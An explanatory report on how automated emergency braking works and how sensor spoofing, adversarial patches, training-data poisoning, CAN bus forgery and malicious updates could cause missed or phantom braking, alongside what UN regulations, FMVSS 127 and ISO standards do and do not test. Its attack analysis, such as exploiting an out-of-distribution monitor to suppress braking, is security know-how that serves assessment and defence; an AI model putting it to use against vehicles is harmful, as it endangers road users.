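# Cyber resilience of automated emergency braking: attacks on sensors and the limits of vehicle safety assurance

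## How automated emergency braking works and how an attack can defeat it

Automated emergency braking (AEB, or AEBS for "system" in regulations) brakes a car automatically when a collision ahead is imminent and the driver has not braked, or has not braked hard enough. Radar, cameras and, in some cars, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) scan the road, and software uses their data to determine whether something is in the way. Much of that software is made up of learned components, which are parts trained on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. AEB is now common equipment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that twenty carmakers have met a pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) that they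 sell in the United States.

AEB can fail in two ways. In missed braking, the car brakes too late for a real obstacle or not at all. In false braking, which drivers often call phantom braking, the car brakes hard although nothing is in the way, and traffic behind may hit it. Glare, snow or a software error can cause either failure, and so can an attacker.

### What AEB prevents

The largest body of field evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval 48.5 to 49.7). The reduction was 55.3%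 for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for fatal or serious ones. The overall reduction was larger for newer cars, rising from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

The analysts did not know how far each car had driven, so they used crashes that AEB cannot affect as a stand-in for time on the road. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* page supports this indirect method, reporting that a separate analysis with actual mileage gave 50%, compared with 48% for the crash-based method.

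If AEB cuts such crashes by about half, as these figures suggest, a fleet whose AEB has silently stopped working would hit the car ahead about twice as often. This estimate is slightly uncertain for two reasons. PARTS counted cars that left the factory with AEB, whether or not the driver had it switched on, so working AEB may prevent more crashes than the estimate implies. Every car with AEB also had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake, so an attack that disabled only the automatic braking would lead to a smaller increase in crashes.

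The benefit for people outside cars is much smaller so far. PARTS found 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists (interval 3.6 to 13.2%).

### What radar, cameras and lidar measure

A braking event begins with the sensors, and each of them has blind spots that an attacker can use.

Automotive radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It reaches 250 m or more and measures closing speed directly from the Doppler shift (the change in the echo's frequency), as Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal note in *CLOCs-R* (2026), a paper on combining all three sensors. Darkness and bad weather have little effect on it, but its echoes are sparse and noisy and don't reliably indicate height. Metal reflects strongly, while wood is almost transparent to radar, according to *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous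 Driving* (2025) reports that pedestrians reflect weakly and that radar is less sensitive to stationary objects.

AEB has difficulty with stationary objects because they all approach a moving car at the car's own speed. A stopped car, a guardrail and a sign above the road therefore give much the same Doppler reading, and a radar that cannot measure height has little other information to distinguish them. The system needs a second sensor, usually a camera, to tell them apart.

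Cameras capture enough detail for software to recognise objects, but they measure distance and speed poorly and work poorly in darkness, glare, rain and fog. Lidar measures position precisely and works at night, but the number of laser points that land on an object falls quickly with distance. In one frame that Beuck and colleagues show, a car 14 m away receives about 2,000 points and a car 63 m away receives 39. Lidar also misses whatever lies in the gaps between its layers of beams, and dark or mirror-like surfaces reflect little light back to the sensor.

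Reviewers disagree on how well lidar copes with bad weather. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes its detection as accurate in many adverse conditions, while *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates it as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust. One comparison on the K-Radar dataset, cited by Beuck and colleagues, favours the second view, at least for snow. In heavy snow, a radar-only detector scored 44.5 for average precision and a lidar detector scored 29.7.

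*Robust Vision Systems* describes how these limits make attacks easier. Low light, bad weather and distance make a camera's classification less reliable, and so easier to mislead with a deceptive pattern. Lidar returns are sparse at long range, which makes it easier to insert false points.

### From detection to full braking

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. Its camera captures many images a second, and a neural network marks each object it finds with a box, a label and a confidence score. Software then discards any box whose score is below a cut-off. The car may not brake for an object whose box is discarded, even if a person could see the object plainly.

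Sensor fusion then combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is ahead. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, distinguish three methods. A system can merge the raw data, the features that each sensor's network extracts, or the objects detected separately from each sensor's data. The choice affects what an attacker has to do. Beuck and colleagues point out that CLOCs, a fusion method of the third kind, can only rescore or remove objects that the lidar detector has proposed, so it cannot recover one that the detector missed. Against such a system, an attacker only has to hide an object from the lidar detector, even if the camera captures it clearly.

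Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that a stray detection in one frame does not trigger the brakes. In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) built a complete emergency braking system on a golf cart. Their radar software accepts an object only after it has appeared in three consecutive updates. A Kalman filter predicts where the object should be next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The software then projects the object's position into the camera image and checks whether that region contains anything solid. If it does, and the time to collision is short enough, an actuator pulls the brake pedal. The camera check counts edges and needs no training, though they say that most deployed systems use a heavier object detector for this step.

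Production cars rarely go straight to full braking. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical sequence from a simulated AEB controller. The controller picks the most important object ahead, which may be a pedestrian stepping out rather than the car in front. As the gap closes, it first alerts the driver. If the driver does too little, it applies partial braking, then stronger partial braking, then full braking.

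### Time to collision and braking distance

The timing of braking depends on the time to collision and the braking distance. The time to collision is d/v, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the closing speed. The braking distance is v²/2a, where a is the deceleration.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m each second. Suppose AEB starts braking 1.2 s before impact, with 13.9 × 1.2 = 16.7 m left, and slows the car at 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The car needs 13.9² / (2 × 9) = 10.7 m to stop, so it stops with 6 m to spare. If an attacker suppresses detection for a while, the car stays at full speed and AEB brakes later. If less than 10.7 m is left when braking starts, the speed at impact is √(v² − 2as), where v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and s is the distance left.

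| Detection suppressed for | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 16.7 m | stops 6 m short |
| 0.4 s | 11.1 m | stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.5 s | 9.7 m | hits at about 15 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 6.9 m | hits at about 30 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 2.8 m | hits at about 43 km/h |

If detection is suppressed for no more than 0.43 s, the car still avoids a collision, but with less margin. Beyond that, the impact energy rises quickly, and after a full second of suppression the car hits with about three quarters of its original kinetic energy. A test that records only whether an attack made the detector fail therefore omits the most important information, which is how long it failed and when.

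The example is optimistic because real brakes take a moment to build up force, which reduces the 0.43 s margin. Higher speed reduces it too. At 100 km/h, a car that starts braking 1.2 s before impact has 33 m to stop but needs 43 m, so it hits at about 47 km/h even without an attacker. Braking must therefore start earlier at higher speeds. Snow also lengthens the stopping distance. At 3 m/s², a plausible deceleration on packed snow, the car in the example would need 32 m. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found cars with AEB over-represented in rear-end crashes on wintry surfaces, on curves and among older drivers. This association does not establish a cause, but it suggests conditions in which AEB may have little margin for an attacker to use up.

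Tracking can prolong or prevent the effect of a short attack. If the software drops an object as soon as detections stop, it must confirm the object again once they resume, so the effect outlasts the attack. If the software keeps predicting the object's position for a few frames, a brief gap in detections may do no harm.

### Why the two failures pull against each other

Every AEB system brakes when the evidence of an obstacle exceeds some threshold. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer real obstacles but brakes more often for shadows and street furniture, and a higher threshold has the opposite effect.

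Akula and colleagues measured this trade-off on their cart. They labelled 317 image regions, half with a real obstacle and half without, and varied the share of edge pixels the camera check required.

| Edge pixels required | Real obstacles confirmed | Confirmations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 100% | 52.6% |
| 2.5% (used on the cart) | 99.4% | 66.4% |
| 5.0% | 82.4% | 82.9% |
| 8.0% | 81.8% | 84.4% |
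| 15.0% | 46.5% | 93.7% |

At the chosen setting, the check missed one obstacle out of 159 and wrongly confirmed 80 empty regions out of 158. On the road, the cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but it also braked in all three sessions where objects stood near its path but not in it. The sample is small, and one person did the labelling. A trained detector should do much better than an edge count, which would reduce the trade-off between missed obstacles and false confirmations, but someone would still have to set its threshold.

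A carmaker cannot make the same choice as Akula and colleagues, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car passes 100,000 harmless objects for every real emergency. A detector that misjudged only one harmless object in 10,000 would brake unnecessarily ten times for every time it braked correctly. Drivers would not tolerate this, and the unnecessary braking would be dangerous in dense traffic.

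The threshold also determines how hard each kind of attack is. If the system brakes on weak evidence, an attacker can easily cause false braking but will struggle to prevent necessary braking. The fusion rule has the same effect. If the car brakes only when radar and camera agree, an attacker must deceive both to cause false braking but only one to prevent necessary braking. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, the reverse is true.

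An attacker might want to cause either missed braking or false braking. Missed braking can injure a pedestrian or the people in the car, and it may pass for ordinary driver error, but it does harm only when the driver also fails to brake. False braking can do harm even when the target car's driver is attentive. It can cause a rear-end collision, block a road, or happen so often that owners switch AEB off and lose its protection.

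### Where an attack can enter

Gautham and colleagues group attacks on AEB by whether they target the sensors, the car's internal network or the computing unit. For cars that rely on neural networks and receive software remotely, it is more useful to group attacks by four entry points.

An attacker can manipulate the scene or signals outside the car. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or network a false signal that it accepts as real, such as a fake radar echo or a laser pulse that lidar registers as an object. Gautham and colleagues note that lidar spoofing can cause emergency braking or keep a vehicle from moving. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a neural network misread a scene. These attacks require no access to the car, but the attacker usually has to be near the road and affects only passing cars.

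An attacker can target the learned component itself by altering its training data, which is called data poisoning, or by changing the trained model. This may happen years before the car goes on sale, and may create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. From the roadside, a poisoned model can look like a patch attack because both cause the system to misread an image. Poisoning adds new errors to the network instead of exploiting the ones it would have without tampering, as a patch does.

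An attacker can also target the CAN bus, the shared wiring and message protocol that the car's control units use to exchange data. Someone with access to it might forge a brake request, alter the reported distance to an obstacle, or stop a unit from sending messages. The car can then respond wrongly even when its perception is correct. Gautham and colleagues list the diagnostic port, Bluetooth and the entertainment system among the possible ways to gain access.

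The last entry point is the software or update chain, which includes the suppliers, build servers and remote updates through which code reaches the car. A malicious update could raise the braking threshold or turn AEB off. This entry point is probably the hardest to reach and has the widest effect, because the same file goes to every car of a model.

### Safety, security and cyber resilience

These terms overlap in everyday use, but an assessor has to keep them apart.

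Safety deals with harm that nobody intended, such as AEB missing a pedestrian because low sun dazzles the camera. Security means keeping an attacker from interfering, for example by having the brake controller reject a forged message because the sender cannot prove its identity.

Cyber resilience is the ability to keep or restore safe behaviour during and after an attack, in addition to keeping attackers out. For example, if a false radar echo gets through, a resilient car compares it with the camera image and finds no support for it. The car then only issues a warning or brakes gently while the doubt lasts, and returns to normal operation once the signal has gone.

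In a simulation, Gautham and colleagues falsified the relative speed between the car and the object ahead at two moments. The controller compensated, and the car still avoided the collision. This shows that an intrusion can succeed without causing a crash, but it is weak evidence about a determined attacker because the disturbances had only a minor effect on braking.

Recovering from a suspected attack is harder than detecting one. If a car switches AEB off for the rest of the journey after every suspicious reading, it prevents further phantom braking but also loses automatic braking for pedestrians. An attacker could then cause missed braking just by making the sensors appear unreliable.

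## What safety approval tests, and what it leaves untested

An assessor who wants to know how AEB behaves under attack already has a good deal of evidence to work from. Before a car goes on sale, its maker drives it at dummy cars and dummy pedestrians on a test track to satisfy regulators. The maker has usually also followed several ISO standards to show that faults, sensor limits and learned components don't create unreasonable danger. This work establishes how the car behaves in ordinary conditions, but it relies on assumptions about why braking systems fail, and many of those assumptions don't hold when someone is trying to cause the failure.

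### UN Regulations 152 and 131

In the European Union and many other countries, an authority must certify that a new vehicle model meets the rules before anyone may sell it, a process called type approval. UN Regulation No. 152 (R152) sets the AEB rules for passenger cars and light vans. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces the text of R152 and would apply it to new models in Australia from November 2027.

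Testers drive the car towards a soft target representing a car, pedestrian or cyclist, on a dry road with enough grip to brake at about 9 m/s². According to *Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026), the regulation requires the car to avoid the collision at speeds up to 40 km/h. From 40 to 60 km/h, the car only has to make the collision less severe, so it can pass and still hit the target.

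R152 assesses false braking mainly through documents. An appendix describes traffic scenes in which a system might brake wrongly. The manufacturer explains how its system handles each one and supplies evidence, which may come from simulation. The testing body can ask for a demonstration. The aim, stated in general terms in the regulation's introduction, is that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off.

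Some safety provisions in UN R152 also affect security. The driver must be able to override AEB at any time by a deliberate action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator hard. An attacker who could forge the signals for these actions on the CAN bus might suppress AEB without deceiving any sensor. The regulation also defines a self-check that continuously monitors for system failures. A radar that receives a false echo has not failed in this sense, because it has power, is correctly aligned and reports what it receives. R152 contains no test of deliberate attempts to deceive the system. A separate regulation, UN R155, covers vehicle cyber security.

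The tests may soon become harder. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed raising the avoidance speed to 50 km/h for car, pedestrian and bicycle targets, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The Commission also wants to test with the target further to one side, at 50% overlap, and to discuss adding stationary pedestrians and cyclists. Cars already on the market met the proposed 50 km/h requirement in nearly every check, which suggests that the present threshold is a poor measure of what current systems can do.

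UN Regulation No. 131 (R131) covers buses and lorries. UNECE (2025), the UN body behind both regulations, says R131 originally covered monotonous motorway driving and now also covers other situations, including driving in towns. Here too the legal minimum is low. The German Federal Ministry of Transport's *Emergency braking systems* reports tests in which lorry systems performed far better at the end of traffic jams than EU rules required. An assessor therefore has to measure the point at which an unattacked vehicle starts to fail, rather than infer it from the approval limit.

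### The US standard and its proposed delay

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own models, and NHTSA can test them afterwards. A 2021 infrastructure law directed the agency to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which is much stricter than R152.

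| | UN R152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | car, pedestrian, cyclist | car, pedestrian |
| Car ahead | avoid contact up to 40 km/h, reduce severity up to 60 km/h | avoid contact up to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly |
| Pedestrian | target crosses the car's path | target crosses, stands still or walks along the road; avoid contact up to 65 km/h in the fastest test |
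| Darkness | no separate night test | pedestrian tests by day and by night |
| False braking | manufacturer's evidence on listed scenes | two track tests at 80 km/h |

AEB must also operate well above the speeds at which the US tests require no contact, up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the upper limit for pedestrians as 45 mph (72 km/h).

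In the false-braking tests, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover road trenches, and then between two parked cars. AEB must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more in either case. The plate is a sensible choice because it reflects radar strongly. But emergencies are so rare that a car could pass both tests and still brake unnecessarily more often than it brakes for a good reason.

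By April 2026, litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether the standard would take effect and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until September 2032 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, with 60 days for public comment.

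NHTSA's main reason is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, so it evidently considers that part of the standard unsettled.

Cathy Chase, president of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) points out that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The 90% figure includes cars regardless of how well their AEB performs, so it does little to address NHTSA's concern about performance at speed and in the dark. NHTSA's evidence is also limited, because it comes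 from cars built about four years before the existing deadline and gives little indication of what carmakers could achieve by 2029.

The proposal would also add a test of whether an AEB system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. This would help against attacks that disable a sensor or cut off its data, provided the system registers the loss as a malfunction. It would probably do little against spoofing, where the sensor works and its data look normal.

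### How two production cars performed

Cellina and colleagues of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre went beyond the approval tests with two recent production cars. In March 2026, at a proving ground in Lelystad in the Netherlands, they made 123 runs towards a stationary dummy car. Of these, 49 tested AEB and 74 tested adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from traffic ahead. Some runs took place at night or with the target off to one side, and in 27 a lead car changed lane suddenly to reveal the target. A run succeeded if the car stopped by itself. If the car had not reacted by the last safe moment, the driver steered away.

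In the standard runs, ACC stopped the car almost every time, though less reliably from 80 km/h upwards. AEB stopped it in every run below 40 km/h, as R152 requires, and less reliably above that. ACC often began to slow the car gently while the target was still some way off. AEB started later and moved almost immediately to hard braking, about a second after an audible warning. AEB is designed to wait until a collision is close, so its lower success rate doesn't mean that its perception is worse.

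The most useful result for security is that the driver's behaviour may prevent AEB from braking. In a few runs, AEB failed to intervene although the conditions were within the limits of R152. Cellina and colleagues measured how steadily the driver held the car's speed between 100 m and 20 m from the target by dividing the standard deviation of the speed by its mean. This ratio averaged 0.028 in seven successful runs and 0.163 in five failed ones (p = 0.021). They suspect that the car treated uneven speed as a sign that the driver was in control and therefore did not brake. They had told their drivers to steer as little as possible because steering could have the same effect.

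This explanation is plausible but inferred from only twelve runs, measured with external instruments rather than the car's internal signals. If it is right, an assessor who lets a human drive during attack tests may record missed braking that the driver caused. Using a driving robot, or at least logging pedal and steering inputs, would let the assessor distinguish the driver's effect from the attack's.

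Their data also show why an attack test needs runs without the attack. They studied the effect of speed in 20 AEB runs at 70 km/h or less, and the driver had to intervene in four. That result is compatible with a true failure rate between about 8% and 42%. If the rate is 20%, five runs under attack have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one failure even if the attack does nothing. The small sample also explains why they found no significant effect of speed on failure (p = 0.45), and they warn against concluding that none exists.

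### ISO 26262 and failures by chance

Track tests cover a handful of situations. For the rest, carmakers rely on analysis. The longest established standard for this analysis is ISO 26262, on functional safety, which deals with danger from malfunctioning electronics. These malfunctions may be random, as when a chip wears out, or systematic, as when a programmer makes a mistake that affects every car.

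The analyst takes each way a function could go wrong, imagines it in a particular driving situation and rates the result on scales that Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out:

| Rating | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain |
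| Exposure | E1: the situation is very improbable | E4: the situation is highly probable |
| Controllability | C0: people can generally control the event | C3: hard or impossible to control |

The ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. A higher level requires more rigorous development and a lower rate of hardware failure. For ratings of 1 and above, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them: a total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management), which means the carmaker's normal quality control is enough.

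If AEB brakes hard for no reason on a motorway with a lorry close behind, people may die (S3) and the driver can do almost nothing about it (C3). If the analyst considers the situation common (E4), the sum is 10 and the function needs ASIL D. If the danger arises only in a rare combination of conditions, such as a heavy lorry following too closely on a wet downhill bend (E1), the sum is 7 and ASIL A is enough.

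That reduction makes sense for a random fault, which is unlikely to coincide with the lorry. But exposure measures how often a situation arises, so a low rating offers no protection against an attacker who can see the road and wait for the lorry. Rating every situation E4 would not solve the problem, because it would treat an attack that needs a laboratory the same as one that needs a printer. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cyber security, instead rates how feasible the attack is.

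An attack can also change controllability. The analyst may assume that a driver will brake when AEB does not, but forward collision warning often relies on the same sensors, so an attack that hides the obstacle may also prevent the warning that would have prompted the driver. Backup components are less useful against attacks than against random failures. Two sensors that each fail independently and at random once in 10,000 hours will very rarely fail in the same hour, but one person can attack both at once.

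The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires organisations to keep their functional safety and cyber security staff in contact. An annex gives guidance on how the two kinds of work affect each other, but the standard has no method for rating an attack.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example when low sun dazzles the camera. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses such cases by having developers identify weaknesses in the design, called functional insufficiencies, and the triggering conditions that turn them into a hazard.

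*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which engineers test the hazardous scenarios they know about, search for ones they don't, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Acceptable usually means something like "no worse than a competent human driver". Engineers convert this into a measurable target, such as Abbaspour and colleagues' example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres.

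An adversarial patch fits this scheme well. The network's tendency to misread certain patterns is a functional insufficiency, and the patch is the triggering condition. But the target is based on the assumption that triggering conditions occur at some natural rate that enough driving or simulation will reveal. Suppose a pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector appears by chance once in a billion kilometres, a rate a thousand times lower than the target allows. Someone could still print the pattern and put it up beside a crossing where 2,000 cars of that model would encounter it each day.

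ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver relying too much on the system, but Borg and colleagues note that it excludes deliberate attacks. An assessor should still ask for the SOTIF analysis, because its list of known triggering conditions shows where the system is weak, and so where an attacker would probably start.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and components that analysts rate as harmless

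ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it under six headings: the safety lifecycle, the derivation of safety requirements, safety analysis, data management, verification and validation, and monitoring after release. Each safety requirement must link to requirements on the training data, and those requirements must link back to it. A manufacturer that modifies an AI system after release must approve the system again before putting it back into use.

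These measures can help against attackers, because traceable data make tampering easier to find and renewed approval gives someone a chance to notice an altered model. But security is not among the six headings. In the example requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive, a system that works out whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 m, the camera image is blurred or noisy, or the weather is moderately bad. Nature or ageing equipment might produce all of these disturbances, but an attacker can falsify the position by much more than 5 m, or compute an image disturbance that looks slight to a person and is the worst possible one for the network.

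Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, mainly argue that safety analysis leaves out too many AI components. Perception software in driver assistance often has a QM rating, on the grounds that the driver is responsible and will step in. Engineers then tend to assume that the software can't cause a hazard and skip the SOTIF analysis.

In one example, a car is driving on an ordinary road beside a motorway. The perception software places it on the motorway and wrongly offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. Functional safety analysis rates the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, which puts the event in QM, the class with no special safety requirements. ISO 21448 still requires a further look at the remaining risk, as it does for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, however rare the situation.

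Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high, so their example illustrates a procedure without measuring the danger. Their point about method is convincing, and it applies to AEB, which may use the same perception software. The possibility of an attack, which they don't discuss, strengthens the argument. If someone could produce the false location at will, the exposure rating of E2 would mean little. With a rating of E4, the sum would be 8 and the component would need ASIL B.

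### A worked example: the SMIRK safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders can't easily see how these standards work in practice. One exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian AEB system that runs in a simulator. Borg and colleagues, from Swedish research and industry, built it and published it in 2022 with its code, its data and a complete safety case for its learned component. Its detector, YOLOv5, is now old, but the structure of the safety argument is still instructive.

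The group derived numerical requirements for the detector from the hazards of missed and false braking. They then limited SMIRK's required operating conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

All the data came from the simulator, which generated 4,928 scenes with one of eight human figures and 100 with a simple shape such as a cone or a cube. Three of the figures appeared in the development data and two in the internal tests. The other three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, were for final verification by engineers who had taken no part in training the model.

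When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than 4 s from collision, the detector decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the out-of-distribution monitor, then checks for inputs unlike the training data. It compresses the part of the image around the object into far fewer numbers and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike the pedestrians in the training data. SMIRK does not brake for an object that the monitor has rejected, and the rejection is permanent.

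On the verification data, the monitor decided whether SMIRK met its requirements:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

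The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the monitor cut them by a factor of 14. In full braking tests, SMIRK started to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 m away. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their results use a looser limit for the requirement in the last row of the table. They first allow two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while their results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

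The monitor also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m about 18-fold. Across all distances it added 2,762 missed detections, of which 2,546 (92%) involved the construction worker and only 13 the businesswoman. This is probably because the worker looked least like the three figures in the training data. The total still met the requirement, so an assessor who read only the totals would not notice that the monitor had particular difficulty with road workers.

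Nobody attacked SMIRK, but this result suggests how someone might. The monitor protects against false braking, and its only response to a strange image is not to brake. An attacker might be able to make SMIRK miss a pedestrian by making the person look unusual enough for the monitor to reject them, without having to fool the detector. A single rejection would last for the rest of the encounter.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their safety case for SMIRK. The simulation had very little variety in the objects that SMIRK should ignore, because someone had to add each object to the scene. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. There was no other traffic, so the tests could not show how false braking would affect a car behind. They gave security a low priority because ISO 21448 excludes it. The software library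 they used for their monitor also includes tools for detecting adversarial inputs, but SMIRK uses only the one for outliers.

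## Defining the system and rating the threats

Carmakers must assess deliberate attacks under a separate set of rules from those for safety approval. They must work out how someone could interfere with the car and what would follow, then rank the threats so that effort goes to the worst ones. The ranking largely determines which attacks are tested, so an attack rated too low may never be tested.

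### UN Regulations 155 and 156

UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) covers motorcycles, cars, buses, lorries and trailers with at least one electronic control unit (UNECE, 2025). *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two tiers of approval. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes it uses to find and manage risks over a vehicle's life. An authority then approves each vehicle type, using technical tests to check that the manufacturer developed it under that system and that the vehicle can detect and respond to attacks. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

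Under R155, the manufacturer assesses its own risks and the authority judges the assessment. The regulation sets no pass-or-fail test for AEB, such as a false radar echo that the car must ignore. Its requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The core of that standard is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates each attack by its impact and feasibility. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a UN workshop that year concluded that R155 had its effect mainly through its TARA requirements. The workshop also warned against using Annex 5, the regulation's list of threats, as a checklist.

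Every manufacturer's assessment must consider the threats in Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. The second requirement matters for AEB because the annex, in its original form, covers physical interference with sensors only in general terms. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) points out that the annex lists the extraction of cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development and the manipulation of electronic hardware. The hardware entry includes altering the data a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The spoofing entry deals with messages that the car receives, such as satellite positioning signals. The original annex doesn't name false radar echoes, laser pulses aimed at lidar, images that mislead a camera or the manipulation of training data. GlobalAutoRegs records that an amendment in force since January 2024 revised the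 explanations and examples for spoofing, so an assessor should work from the amended text.

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers software updates and the system a manufacturer uses to manage them. It entered into force in January 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). Each version of approval-relevant software gets an identification number, whose first part refers to the UN regulation concerned. An inspector can use this number to find out which version of the braking software a car carries, but not whether someone tampered with the training data before the manufacturer built that version. If an update fails, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state, as UL's *software update management systems according unece r156* explains. Amendments in preparation in September 2025 may require manufacturers to change their update management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs'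 *UN R156* (2025).

Two newer EU laws leave cars mostly to type approval. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products with digital elements, but exempts those that the EU's General Safety Regulation for vehicles already covers. A plug-in device that a driver buys separately for the diagnostic port would probably not be exempt. The AI Act, also from 2024, does not apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to type-approved vehicles, but the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. They include protection against data poisoning and against inputs designed to mislead a model. Annex 5 leaves out these threats, and the AI Act does not directly require carmakers to address them in AEB.

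### Drawing the boundary and listing what to protect

A TARA begins with the item definition, which states what belongs to the system and what it connects to. Berdich and Groza, in *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*, define the system narrowly as a camera, a radar and a driver-assistance control unit, connected by one CAN bus. A second CAN bus carries braking requests from the driver-assistance unit to the stability control unit, which operates the brakes.

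*Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Della Monica, Munjal and colleagues, 2025) includes more parts in the system, such as the steering angle sensor, the wheel speed sensors, the airbag unit and the engine control. With this wider boundary, the analysis covers more ways an attack could reach the brakes. For example, the radar in their design uses the steering angle to work out where the car is heading, so a false angle could make it assess the wrong path.

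Neither boundary includes the data and tools that produce the camera's neural network. An assessor who copied either diagram would have nowhere to record an attack on the training data.

The next step is to list the assets, the things that need protection. Berdich and Groza consider only CAN messages and assume that the firmware and hardware are already secure. They choose five signals: the requested deceleration, the throttle, the distance to the obstacle, the relative speed and the car's own speed. For each signal, they consider what happens if someone changes the message (a loss of integrity) or if it never arrives (a loss of availability), which gives ten damage scenarios. They rate the safety impact as severe whenever integrity is lost, but as moderate whenever availability is lost because a driver who sees a warning can take over.

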